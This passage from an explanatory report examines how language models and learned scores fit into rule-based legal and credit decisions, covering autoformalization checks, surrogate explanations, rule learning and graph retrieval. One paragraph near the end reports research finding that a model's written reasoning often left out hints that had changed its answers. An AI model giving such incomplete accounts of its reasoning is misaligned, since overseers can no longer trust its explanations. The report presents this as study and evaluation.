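The first error alone would have hidden the conflict, because a program with one reading has nothing to compare it with. GPT-5 found the errors by comparing the program with code by Lawsky, a tax scholar who had already identified the conflict. The corrected program then searched other combinations of facts. If one spouse meets every requirement and the other has completed *P* of the required 24 months, the table of results follows a simple formula:

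```
separate limits:  250,000 + 250,000 × P/24
joint limit:      500,000 × P/24
difference:       250,000 × (1 − P/24)
```

The two readings agree only when *P* reaches 24. That result is useful to someone drafting a law, but the experiment doesn't show that the method can find an unknown conflict, because the researchers knew which conflict to look for and a tax regulation had already settled it in favour of separate limits.

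### Checking a chatbot's answers against rules

Companies also sell software that uses rules to check what a language model has written, such as Automated Reasoning checks from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. A company uploads a document such as its mortgage policy, and the software turns it into formal rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), a language model does this translation. When a chatbot later answers a customer, the software translates the question and answer into logic and compares them with the rules. According to AWS, the possible results include "valid" if the answer is correct under the rules, "invalid" if it isn't, and "satisfiable" if it could be true or false depending on further assumptions.

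In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules. The guarantee can cover only the logical comparison, not the translation of text into logic. AWS's technical reference, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*, lists a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that translation, which would be unnecessary if the translation were certain.

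Suppose the grant agency has a chatbot that tells Alma's owner, "Your firm has 20 employees, so it meets the size limit." The correct result is "satisfiable", because whether Alma meets the limit depends on which companies it controls. But if the software translates "20 employees" as the headcount of the whole group, the result is "valid", and the owner gets wrong advice even though the logic is correct.

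Companies can test the rules on sample questions with known answers, which the software can generate from the uploaded document, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). Generated questions save work, but a company should also have someone write questions without seeing the rules or the generated tests, since software that misreads a clause when writing the rules may misread it the same way when writing the tests. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only report their findings, and the company's own software has to determine whether to send the answer, rewrite it or request more information. A wrong answer can therefore still reach the customer if that software doesn't act on the findings.

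### Catching translation errors

The simplest safeguard is to let the system leave some cases for a person to decide. The grant agency could do this whenever the program fails to run, a required fact is missing or the consistency check finds a contradiction. It could also require two methods to give the same answer. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted GPT-4.1's answers only if direct answering and the hand-written rules gave the same tax, none of the accepted answers were wrong. But the system answered only 47 of the 100 cases. At that rate, the agency's staff would have to decide 10,600 of its 20,000 cases.

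Running the same method twice is a weak check for mistakes. GPT-5 with hand-written rules got 9 of 100 cases wrong in a single run, and two runs agreed on a wrong answer in six cases. If mistakes in the two runs were independent, they would agree on a wrong answer in at most about 0.8% of cases (0.09 × 0.09). The model tends to misread the same text in the same way, so a second translation is more useful if it comes from a different model or method.

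In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) use a language model to translate a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. After attempts at repair, the rules that still failed had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original wording as those that passed, as measured by a separate program that compares the meaning of texts.

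The researchers warn that a rule can pass and still be wrong, as an example from the grant scheme shows:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original text | "more than 50% of the shares" |
| First translation into logic | `S >= 50` |
| Back into English | "at least 50% of the shares" |
| Second translation into logic | `S >= 50` |

The two logical versions match, but both wrongly treat a firm as having control at exactly 50%. A lawyer could spot the error by comparing the two English versions, without reading any code. A failed test doesn't prove that the first translation was wrong, because the mistake may have happened in translating back.

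For the facts of a case, a person should see each one next to the sentence it came from. The record for Birk's stake could look like this:

```
fact      owns(birk, corda, 25)
source    shareholder agreement, page 4: "Birk shall hold one quarter
          of the shares on completion of the sale"
written   by language model, version 3, instructions 7
checked   by case officer, 12 March 2026
result    rejected: sale not completed
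```

If officers catch nine in ten wrong facts and introduce no new ones, the error rate per fact falls from 1% to 0.1%. The share of cases in which all twelve facts are correct then rises from 89% to 98.8% (0.999¹²). If there isn't time to check everything, officers should start with the facts that could reverse the decision. The agency can find these by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the rules. When a register supplies structured facts, the agency doesn't need a language model to extract them.

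An officer can't tell from a list of extracted facts what the model left out. If the agreement gives Alma a further 10% of Corda and the model skips that sentence, the list still looks complete. For a sample of files, the officer should therefore read the documents and write down the relevant facts before looking at the model's list, then compare the two.

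## Decisions that depend on statistical learned models

A rule engine can rely on statistical scores from learned models as well as on facts extracted by a language model, and many organisations use such scores. They are harder to check than extracted facts because no document contains the right score, whereas an officer can compare "Birk owns 25% of Corda" with a contract.

### A score of 0.59

Suppose Dorn applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model estimates the probability that a firm will repay, and a rule refuses any firm below 0.60:

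```
score(dorn, 0.59).
refuse_loan(X) :- score(X, S), S < 0.60.
```

The proof is complete and correct, because 0.59 is less than 0.60 and the rule matches the bank's policy. A replay would give the same result. But the proof doesn't explain why the score is 0.59, which Dorn's owner will want to know.

The bank's model might be a random forest, a common choice for data in tables. A forest consists of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the application, such as whether the firm is more than four years old, and ends in a vote. If 295 of 500 trees predict that Dorn will repay, the score is 295 / 500 = 0.59. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, point out that each path through a tree is an if-then rule, which is often easy to read. But the score depends on 500 of these rules, one from each tree. Dorn would have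 got the loan with five more votes from any of the 205 trees that voted against it.

A neural network is even harder to read. It multiplies the inputs by many fitted weights, adds up the results and passes them through more layers of the same kind. A weight of −0.37 in the second layer doesn't usually correspond to any condition a person could name.

The bank could give a faithful account by printing all 500 paths, but the Court of Justice has held that a description of every step isn't enough if the applicant can't readily understand it.

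Software often explains such models by changing the inputs and measuring how the output changes. Stardog, which sells knowledge graph software, shows a proof tree for anything its engine infers from rules, but treats a learned model as an opaque function and suggests using a partial dependence plot. To find the effect of a director on predicted box-office earnings, a program assigns that director to every film in the database and averages the predictions. The bank could likewise give every past applicant 12 employees and average the scores. The result describes the model's average behaviour, which may differ from its behaviour in Dorn's case. The average also includes unrealistic cases, such as a firm with 12 employees and a payroll of 90 million euros.

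### Rules that imitate the model

Another approach is to find a short set of rules that gives the same answers as the model. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described an influential method, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. It builds a single decision tree by querying a neural network:

1. The network classifies the training cases, and TREPAN learns from these answers instead of the true outcomes.
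2. TREPAN picks the branch with the most room for improvement. It multiplies the share of cases that reach a branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
3. It looks for the question that best splits the cases in that branch. If there are fewer than 1,000 cases, it invents more that fit the branch and has the network classify them.
4. It stops when the tree has 15 questions or when nearly every case in each branch gets the same answer from the network.

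If 40% of cases reach one branch and the tree's output differs from the model's for 10% of those, the branch scores 0.04. A branch reached by 10% of cases, with different outputs for half of them, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands that one first.

The invented cases give TREPAN an advantage over ordinary tree-learning programs, which have few examples left by the time they reach the lower branches. In the table, fidelity is the share of test cases in which the tree and the network gave the same answer:

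| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of ordinary tree | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than the ordinary ones on all four tasks, so an organisation might reasonably use such a tree to make decisions. Using it to explain the network's decisions is riskier. At 95% fidelity, the tree would predict a different outcome from the network in 50,000 of a million decisions, and an explanation based on the tree would then give reasons for the opposite result. The bank can at least find these cases by comparing the tree's outcomes with the network's.

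In the other 950,000 cases the outcomes match, but the reasons may differ. Suppose the bank's model gives lower scores to firms in certain postcodes, and most firms there happen to be young. A tree that uses only the firm's age could agree with the model almost every time. The bank would tell Dorn's owner that the firm is too young, so the owner would wait two years, apply again from the same address and get another refusal.

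Mairhöfer and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch does occur. They compared 12 ways of using a simpler model to represent a random forest, using 11 simulations and 67 real or standard datasets. They measured whether each simpler model made the same predictions as the forest and used the same variables, and no method was best at everything. In simulations where each factor adds to the result, a linear model reproduced the predictions well but matched the forest's use of variables poorly. In another simulation, where one variable determines which three of six others matter, the method that picks out the forest's most typical tree came closest to the forest's use of variables but was the worst at reproducing its predictions.

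The study also found that the main archive for the programming language R had removed three of the tested packages because of unresolved problems. A bank that may have to reproduce an explanation years later should therefore keep its own copy of the software.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a stricter test to find simple rules that can stand in for large networks trained in advance to make predictions from tables. A rule must closely match the network's predictions, and must still match them after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the network named in the rule. The bank could run a rough version of this test without examining the inside of its model. If the tree uses only the firm's age, changing the postcode on Dorn's application should leave the score at 0.59.

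According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a program can turn any forest of decision trees into a single tree that behaves identically, which raises fidelity to 100%. But even the smallest such tree may be too large to read, and checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard.

An average fidelity can also hide weak spots. *ReasonX* (2026), a method for reasoning over decision trees, gives each final branch its own fidelity, so an officer could see that an explanation comes from an unreliable part of the tree. The scores near the threshold need the most care. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote simple stand-ins for 32 models that predict death or dependency in patients. It could only query the models, and typically took 16 minutes.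 On average, the stand-ins' predictions differed from the models' by 0.126 in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For a score of 0.59, an error of that size gives:

```
log-odds of 0.59   = ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.364
0.364 − 0.126      = 0.238, a score of 0.56
0.364 + 0.126      = 0.490, a score of 0.62
```

An error of average size could therefore turn Dorn's refusal into an approval. The neural networks in the study had an average error of 0.269, more than twice as large.

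Explanation software can have bugs. LIME, a popular tool, explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour on similar cases. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the researchers at first read the wrong entry in LIME's output. This reversed every explanation, so a factor that raised the score appeared to lower it. They now guard against the mistake by running the tool on a model whose output is known to rise with one input and checking that the explanation has the right sign, a simple test that any bank could copy.

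### Learning rules from the start

An organisation can avoid the imitation problem by learning rules directly from past cases and deciding with those rules. Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that learns such rules. It takes background knowledge and lists of positive and negative examples, and looks for rules that, together with the background knowledge, derive every positive example and no negative one. With real data, programs accept rules that give the correct result for most examples.

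Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, present a program of this kind that learns rules with exceptions. They explain the method with a small example, in which Tweety and Et are birds that fly, Kitty is a cat and Polly is a penguin. The program first looks for the condition that best separates the flyers from the others, and finds "is a bird". This wrongly includes Polly, and no further condition helps. The program therefore swaps the positive and negative examples and looks for whatever sets Polly apart from the birds that fly. The result is:

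```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The program can swap the examples again to learn exceptions to exceptions. s(CASP) can run the finished rules and print a proof in English, as it does for rules that lawyers write.

On American census data with 32,561 records, FOLD-R++ learned 13 rules for predicting whether a person earns at most 50,000 dollars a year. The proof for one 18-year-old relies on finding no evidence that the person is married and no exception that applies. American lenders may not refuse credit because of marital status, so a lawyer who read this rule would remove it. Wang and Gupta note that people can edit the rules without retraining, which is much harder with a neural network. Someone would still need to check whether other conditions act as proxies for marital status.

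Readable rules may also make no sense. One of the 13 rules requires a value above 199,136 in a column called `fnlwgt`. The census office uses this weight to estimate how many people a record represents, so it doesn't explain anyone's income. A person can notice this by reading the rules, but measuring their accuracy alone won't reveal it.

The organisation can prevent some of these problems by restricting which terms a learned rule may contain. *LearnAD* (2026), which learns rules for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain networks, uses a method that sets such restrictions through declarations. A bank could use these declarations to keep marital status and postcodes out of its rules from the start.

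### How accurate are learned rules?

Wang and Gupta compared FOLD-R++ with XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, later tested it against random forests and other models. The table gives the share of correct predictions:

| Task | Rules, 2021 test | XGBoost, 2021 test | Rules, 2025 test | Random forest, 2025 test |
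|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income in the census | 84% | 86% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Rain in Australia | 78% | 83% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Heart disease | 79% | 80% | 74% | 79% |
| Proteins in E. coli | 96% | 76% | 95% | 96% |
| Kidney disease | 99% | 98% | 62% | 100% |

The rules usually lose a few points of accuracy, but two rows look odd. XGBoost's 76% on the E. coli data probably reflects a poor set-up, since the random forest later reached 96%. The rules' 62% on the kidney disease data is close to what a program would score by declaring everyone ill, because 250 of the 400 patients have the disease. Wielinga and Heyninck had to convert the rules and multiply the numbers by ten to run them in a different engine, so a conversion fault may have caused the low score.

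Murthy, Sebastian and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of FOLD-SE vs. FOLD-R++ in Binary Classification*, report that a newer version, FOLD-SE, equalled or beat XGBoost on all seven datasets they tried and scored 100% on five of them. On a set of glass samples, it scored 100% against XGBoost's 72%. These results need checking, because the researchers added an ID column to the files before uploading them to FOLD-SE. The usual copies of several of these datasets are sorted by category, so a row number alone could reveal the answer. The researchers also ran the two programs on different platforms.

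Wielinga and Heyninck's system uses the opaque model when its confidence is above 0.6 and the learned rules otherwise. Combining the two helped weak models a lot. One model's accuracy on autism screening rose from 72.6% to 94.0%, though the rules alone had reached 93.4%. The combination made the random forest slightly worse on the same task.

The system also produces an explanation from the rules when the opaque model makes the decision, which is dangerous. In one case, a neural network correctly classified a tumour as malignant with almost complete confidence, but the rules classified it as benign. The system kept the network's answer, but its explanation supported the wrong answer. Wielinga and Heyninck acknowledge the problem. In another of their examples, a heart patient meets the conditions of a rule for "no disease" and none of the exceptions they discuss, yet the system's answer is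 "disease". Perhaps one of the rule's other exceptions applied, but a doctor couldn't tell that from the explanation they give.

### Is an opaque model worth it?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned in part that an explanation matching the model in every respect would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), which argues against her position, lists other objections from critics, including that explanation tools have produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

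According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), Rudin also finds little difference in accuracy between complex and readable models when the data is structured and its features are meaningful, though finding a good readable model may take time and expertise.

Recent tests partly support her on data in tables. They often measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared models on 40 datasets, 24 of them real. His readable models had an average AUC within 0.014 of opaque ensembles of decision trees. If a bank compared firms that repay with firms that don't, a gap of 0.014 would mean ranking 140 fewer of every 10,000 pairs correctly. An explainable boosting machine, a readable model that adds up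 one curve for each feature and a few tables for pairs of features, did slightly better than his models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the same readable method above XGBoost on a collection of datasets for predicting a number.

However, models called "readable" vary widely in complexity. Krishnamoorthy notes that the boosting machine needs much larger lookup tables than his own models, which have roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts than the opaque ensembles.

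The accuracy gap was slightly larger in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, where an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. This means the opaque model correctly ranked about 170 more of every 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The paper argues that a bank in this position could keep the accurate model and explain it afterwards. As evidence, it reports that new predictors built from the explanations alone performed almost as well as the opaque model. It acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could also do well for the wrong reasons. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate. It also describes a public policy study that found no direct trade-off and no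 sign that readable models are always easier to explain.

For tables of named facts, an organisation should therefore start with a readable model and use an opaque one only if it is clearly better on the organisation's own cases. Images and free text don't start out as named facts. A computer receives a photograph as millions of brightness values, and a rule such as "refuse if pixel 40,312 is brighter than 0.6" would be useless even if it were accurate. Rules become useful only once the image has been turned into named features, and neural networks are much better at that step than readable models.

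### Predicting missing links

Learned models can also guess facts that are missing from a knowledge graph. The grant agency might want to know whether Dorn is connected to another company in a way the register doesn't show.

One method gives every entity and relation a list of numbers, called an embedding. In TransE, an early and simple version, the numbers for the first entity plus those for the relation should come close to those for the second entity. With two numbers each, the calculation might look like this:

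```
alma = (1, 2)     owns = (2, 1)     alma + owns = (3, 3)

birk = (3, 3)     distance 0, so a link is likely
dorn = (7, 0)     distance 5, so a link is unlikely
```

Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them until recorded links have smaller distances than made-up ones. Real systems use hundreds of numbers per entity, and no individual number has a specific meaning. If Alma's owner asked why the system predicted that Alma owns part of another company, the only direct answer would be that the numbers are close together.

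Rule-based predictors are easier to question. AnyBURL, for example, samples paths through the graph, turns them into general rules and counts how often each rule is right. It might learn a rule like this one:

```
0.70   same_group(X, Y) :- same_address(X, Y), same_director(X, Y).
```

The 0.70 means that 70% of the company pairs that share an address and a director have a recorded group link. Alma's owner could check the address and the director, and reply that the address belongs to an accountant who serves 200 firms. *The Joint Knowledge Graph Labs* (Bellomarini, Blasi and colleagues) describes work with both methods, partly on company graphs, and suggests rule learning where people need to fully understand the underlying knowledge.

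Some tools explain an embedding's prediction afterwards by naming the recorded facts that seem to have caused it. To test such an explanation, a researcher deletes those facts, retrains the embeddings and checks whether the predicted link becomes less likely. Its likelihood should fall further than it does after deleting the same number of randomly chosen facts about the same company. An explanation that passes this test shows what influenced the prediction, but not that the link exists.

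Neither method can establish that Birk owns a share of Corda, because ownership comes from a purchase or some other legal event, and a pattern among similar companies does not prove that such an event took place. The agency should use predicted links only to choose which files to investigate and keep them out of the facts that decide cases.

### Language models that answer from a graph

A language model can also answer questions directly, using documents or facts that a search program retrieves for it. The search leaves a trail that may look like a proof. In *Auditable by Construction*, Lunyakin (2026) tested how useful such a trail is for company finance.

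His system stores companies, their annual reports, individual pages and financial concepts in a graph. To answer a question about Amazon's net income in 2019, the search started from the nodes for Amazon, net income and 2019, and followed links to page 37 of Amazon's 2019 report. It recorded why it chose each starting point, which links it followed and which it rejected. An ordinary keyword search ranked a page from Nike's report first and recorded only a similarity score to explain the ranking. The language model gave the right answer, $11,588 million, in both cases.

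Lunyakin ran 145 such questions with a small language model, Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | No documents | Keyword search | Graph search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, strict automatic scoring | 4.1% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answers, reviewed sample of 30 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 30.0% |
| Citation score, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.463 | 0.515 |
| Retrieved evidence about the wrong company | None retrieved | 16.8% | 0% |
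| Retrieved evidence from the wrong period | None retrieved | 23.0% | 20.5% |

The citation score combines the share of cited items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model cited. The graph search had a higher citation score, and a fixed rule kept it from ever using another company's report. It didn't produce more correct answers by the automatic measure, but a sample of 30 is too small to settle the question. A stronger model would probably answer more questions correctly, but the test was also made easier by having the system search 189 prepared extracts instead of whole reports.

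All 426 items that the graph search selected had a complete chain back to a company, report and page. Repeating the search gave the same selection for all 145 questions. Yet most of the answers were wrong, even under the more generous review. A complete chain is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Lunyakin also reports that the system doesn't record why the final ranking leaves out a suitable page.

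The trail doesn't show how the language model uses the retrieved text. The model might take the figure from page 37, reproduce it from training data, or misread the page and cite it anyway. Lunyakin lists the share of statements that follow from the retrieved evidence as something still to measure. A simple test would be to change 11,588 to 12,588 on a copy of the page and ask again. If the answer is still 11,588, the model isn't relying on the page for that figure.

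A model can write out its reasoning, but that text is also a model output and can leave out factors that affected the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may behave differently, so an organisation that wants to rely on written reasoning has to repeat such tests on the model it uses. When the answer is a number or a yes or no that follows from recorded facts, deriving it with a rule engine is safer.

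### Neural networks inside a logic program

DeepProbLog and Scallop connect neural networks to logic more closely. A neural predicate is a condition whose truth a network estimates. Suppose Birk's staff number exists only on a scanned form. In DeepProbLog, one line makes a network's reading of a digit available to the rules:

```
nn(digit_net, [Image], D, [0,1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
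```

Suppose the network gives the first digit a 100% chance of being 1, and the second a 90% chance of being 8 and a 10% chance of being 3. If Birk has 18 employees, Alma's group has 53 and is too large. If Birk has 13, the group has 48 and qualifies. The engine evaluates both cases and calculates a 90% probability that the group is too large.

Developers can also use the logic engine's result to train the network. Because the engine calculates the final probability from the network's outputs, a training program can work out how each output affected that probability and adjust the network's weights. In a demonstration of DeepProbLog, a network learned to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. Scallop supports the same kind of training in a language based on Datalog. To save time, it can keep only the most likely proofs of each conclusion, which makes the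 final probability approximate.

If the training labels show only whether a group had fewer than 50 employees, the network could confuse 8 with 9 and still get the labels right, because that difference rarely affects them. The proof would then contain a false staff number even though the decision was correct.

For Alma's case, an auditor could check the steps as follows:

| Step | Can an auditor follow the reasons? |
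|---|---|
| From the image to a probability for each digit | No, but a person can read the form and compare |
| From digits to Birk's staff number | Yes |
| From shareholdings to control of Birk and Corda | Yes |
| From staff numbers to a total and its probability | Yes, if the engine kept every relevant proof |
| From a probability to a refusal | Yes, but the threshold needs a legal basis |

The first step is opaque but does little harm, because anyone can check the form to see whether the digit is an 8. There is no similar way to check whether 0.59 is right for Dorn. Learned models are therefore much safer in a rule-based system when they recognise something a person can verify than when they predict something that hasn't happened yet.

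### A procedure for mixed systems

An organisation that still wants to use a learned score can take some precautions. The first is to label the score, so that nobody mistakes it for a fact from a register. The bank's record for Dorn might be:

```
fact      score(dorn, 0.59)
origin    learned: credit model 7, trained on loans from 2018 to 2024
inputs    facts F11 to F24, each with its source
error     scores 0.60 to 0.65: model expected 63% to repay, 66% did
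          scores below 0.60: not measured
effect    the bank would have lent at 0.60 or more
```

The record has to include the model version because a retrained model may give the same firm a different score. It also needs the measured error for similar cases, since the average error over all applicants is a poor guide to the error near the threshold. The bank in this example has no such measurement for firms like Dorn because it refuses every applicant scoring below 0.60 and never learns how many would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of them.

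Next, the bank should test how often a typical error in the score would change the outcome. It can rerun last year's applications with every score raised and then lowered by that amount, and count how many results change. If 1,200 of 20,000 change, those firms are too close to the threshold for the bank to rely on the score, and a loan officer should decide similar cases in future. The bank should run the same comparison before it introduces a new model version, and look closely at any firm whose result changes even though its circumstances are the same.

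Dorn also needs a way to contest the refusal. It can correct inputs, such as an old turnover figure, and the bank can then recalculate the score. It should be able to submit evidence the model doesn't use, such as a large new order. Dorn can also question the threshold. If the scores are accurate, 59 of every 100 firms with Dorn's score would repay, so the refusal reflects how much risk the bank wants to take. Someone at the bank should be able to defend that choice.

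The officer who hears the complaint must have the authority to override the score. The bank should count how often officers do so, because if they almost never do, the score still determines the decision.
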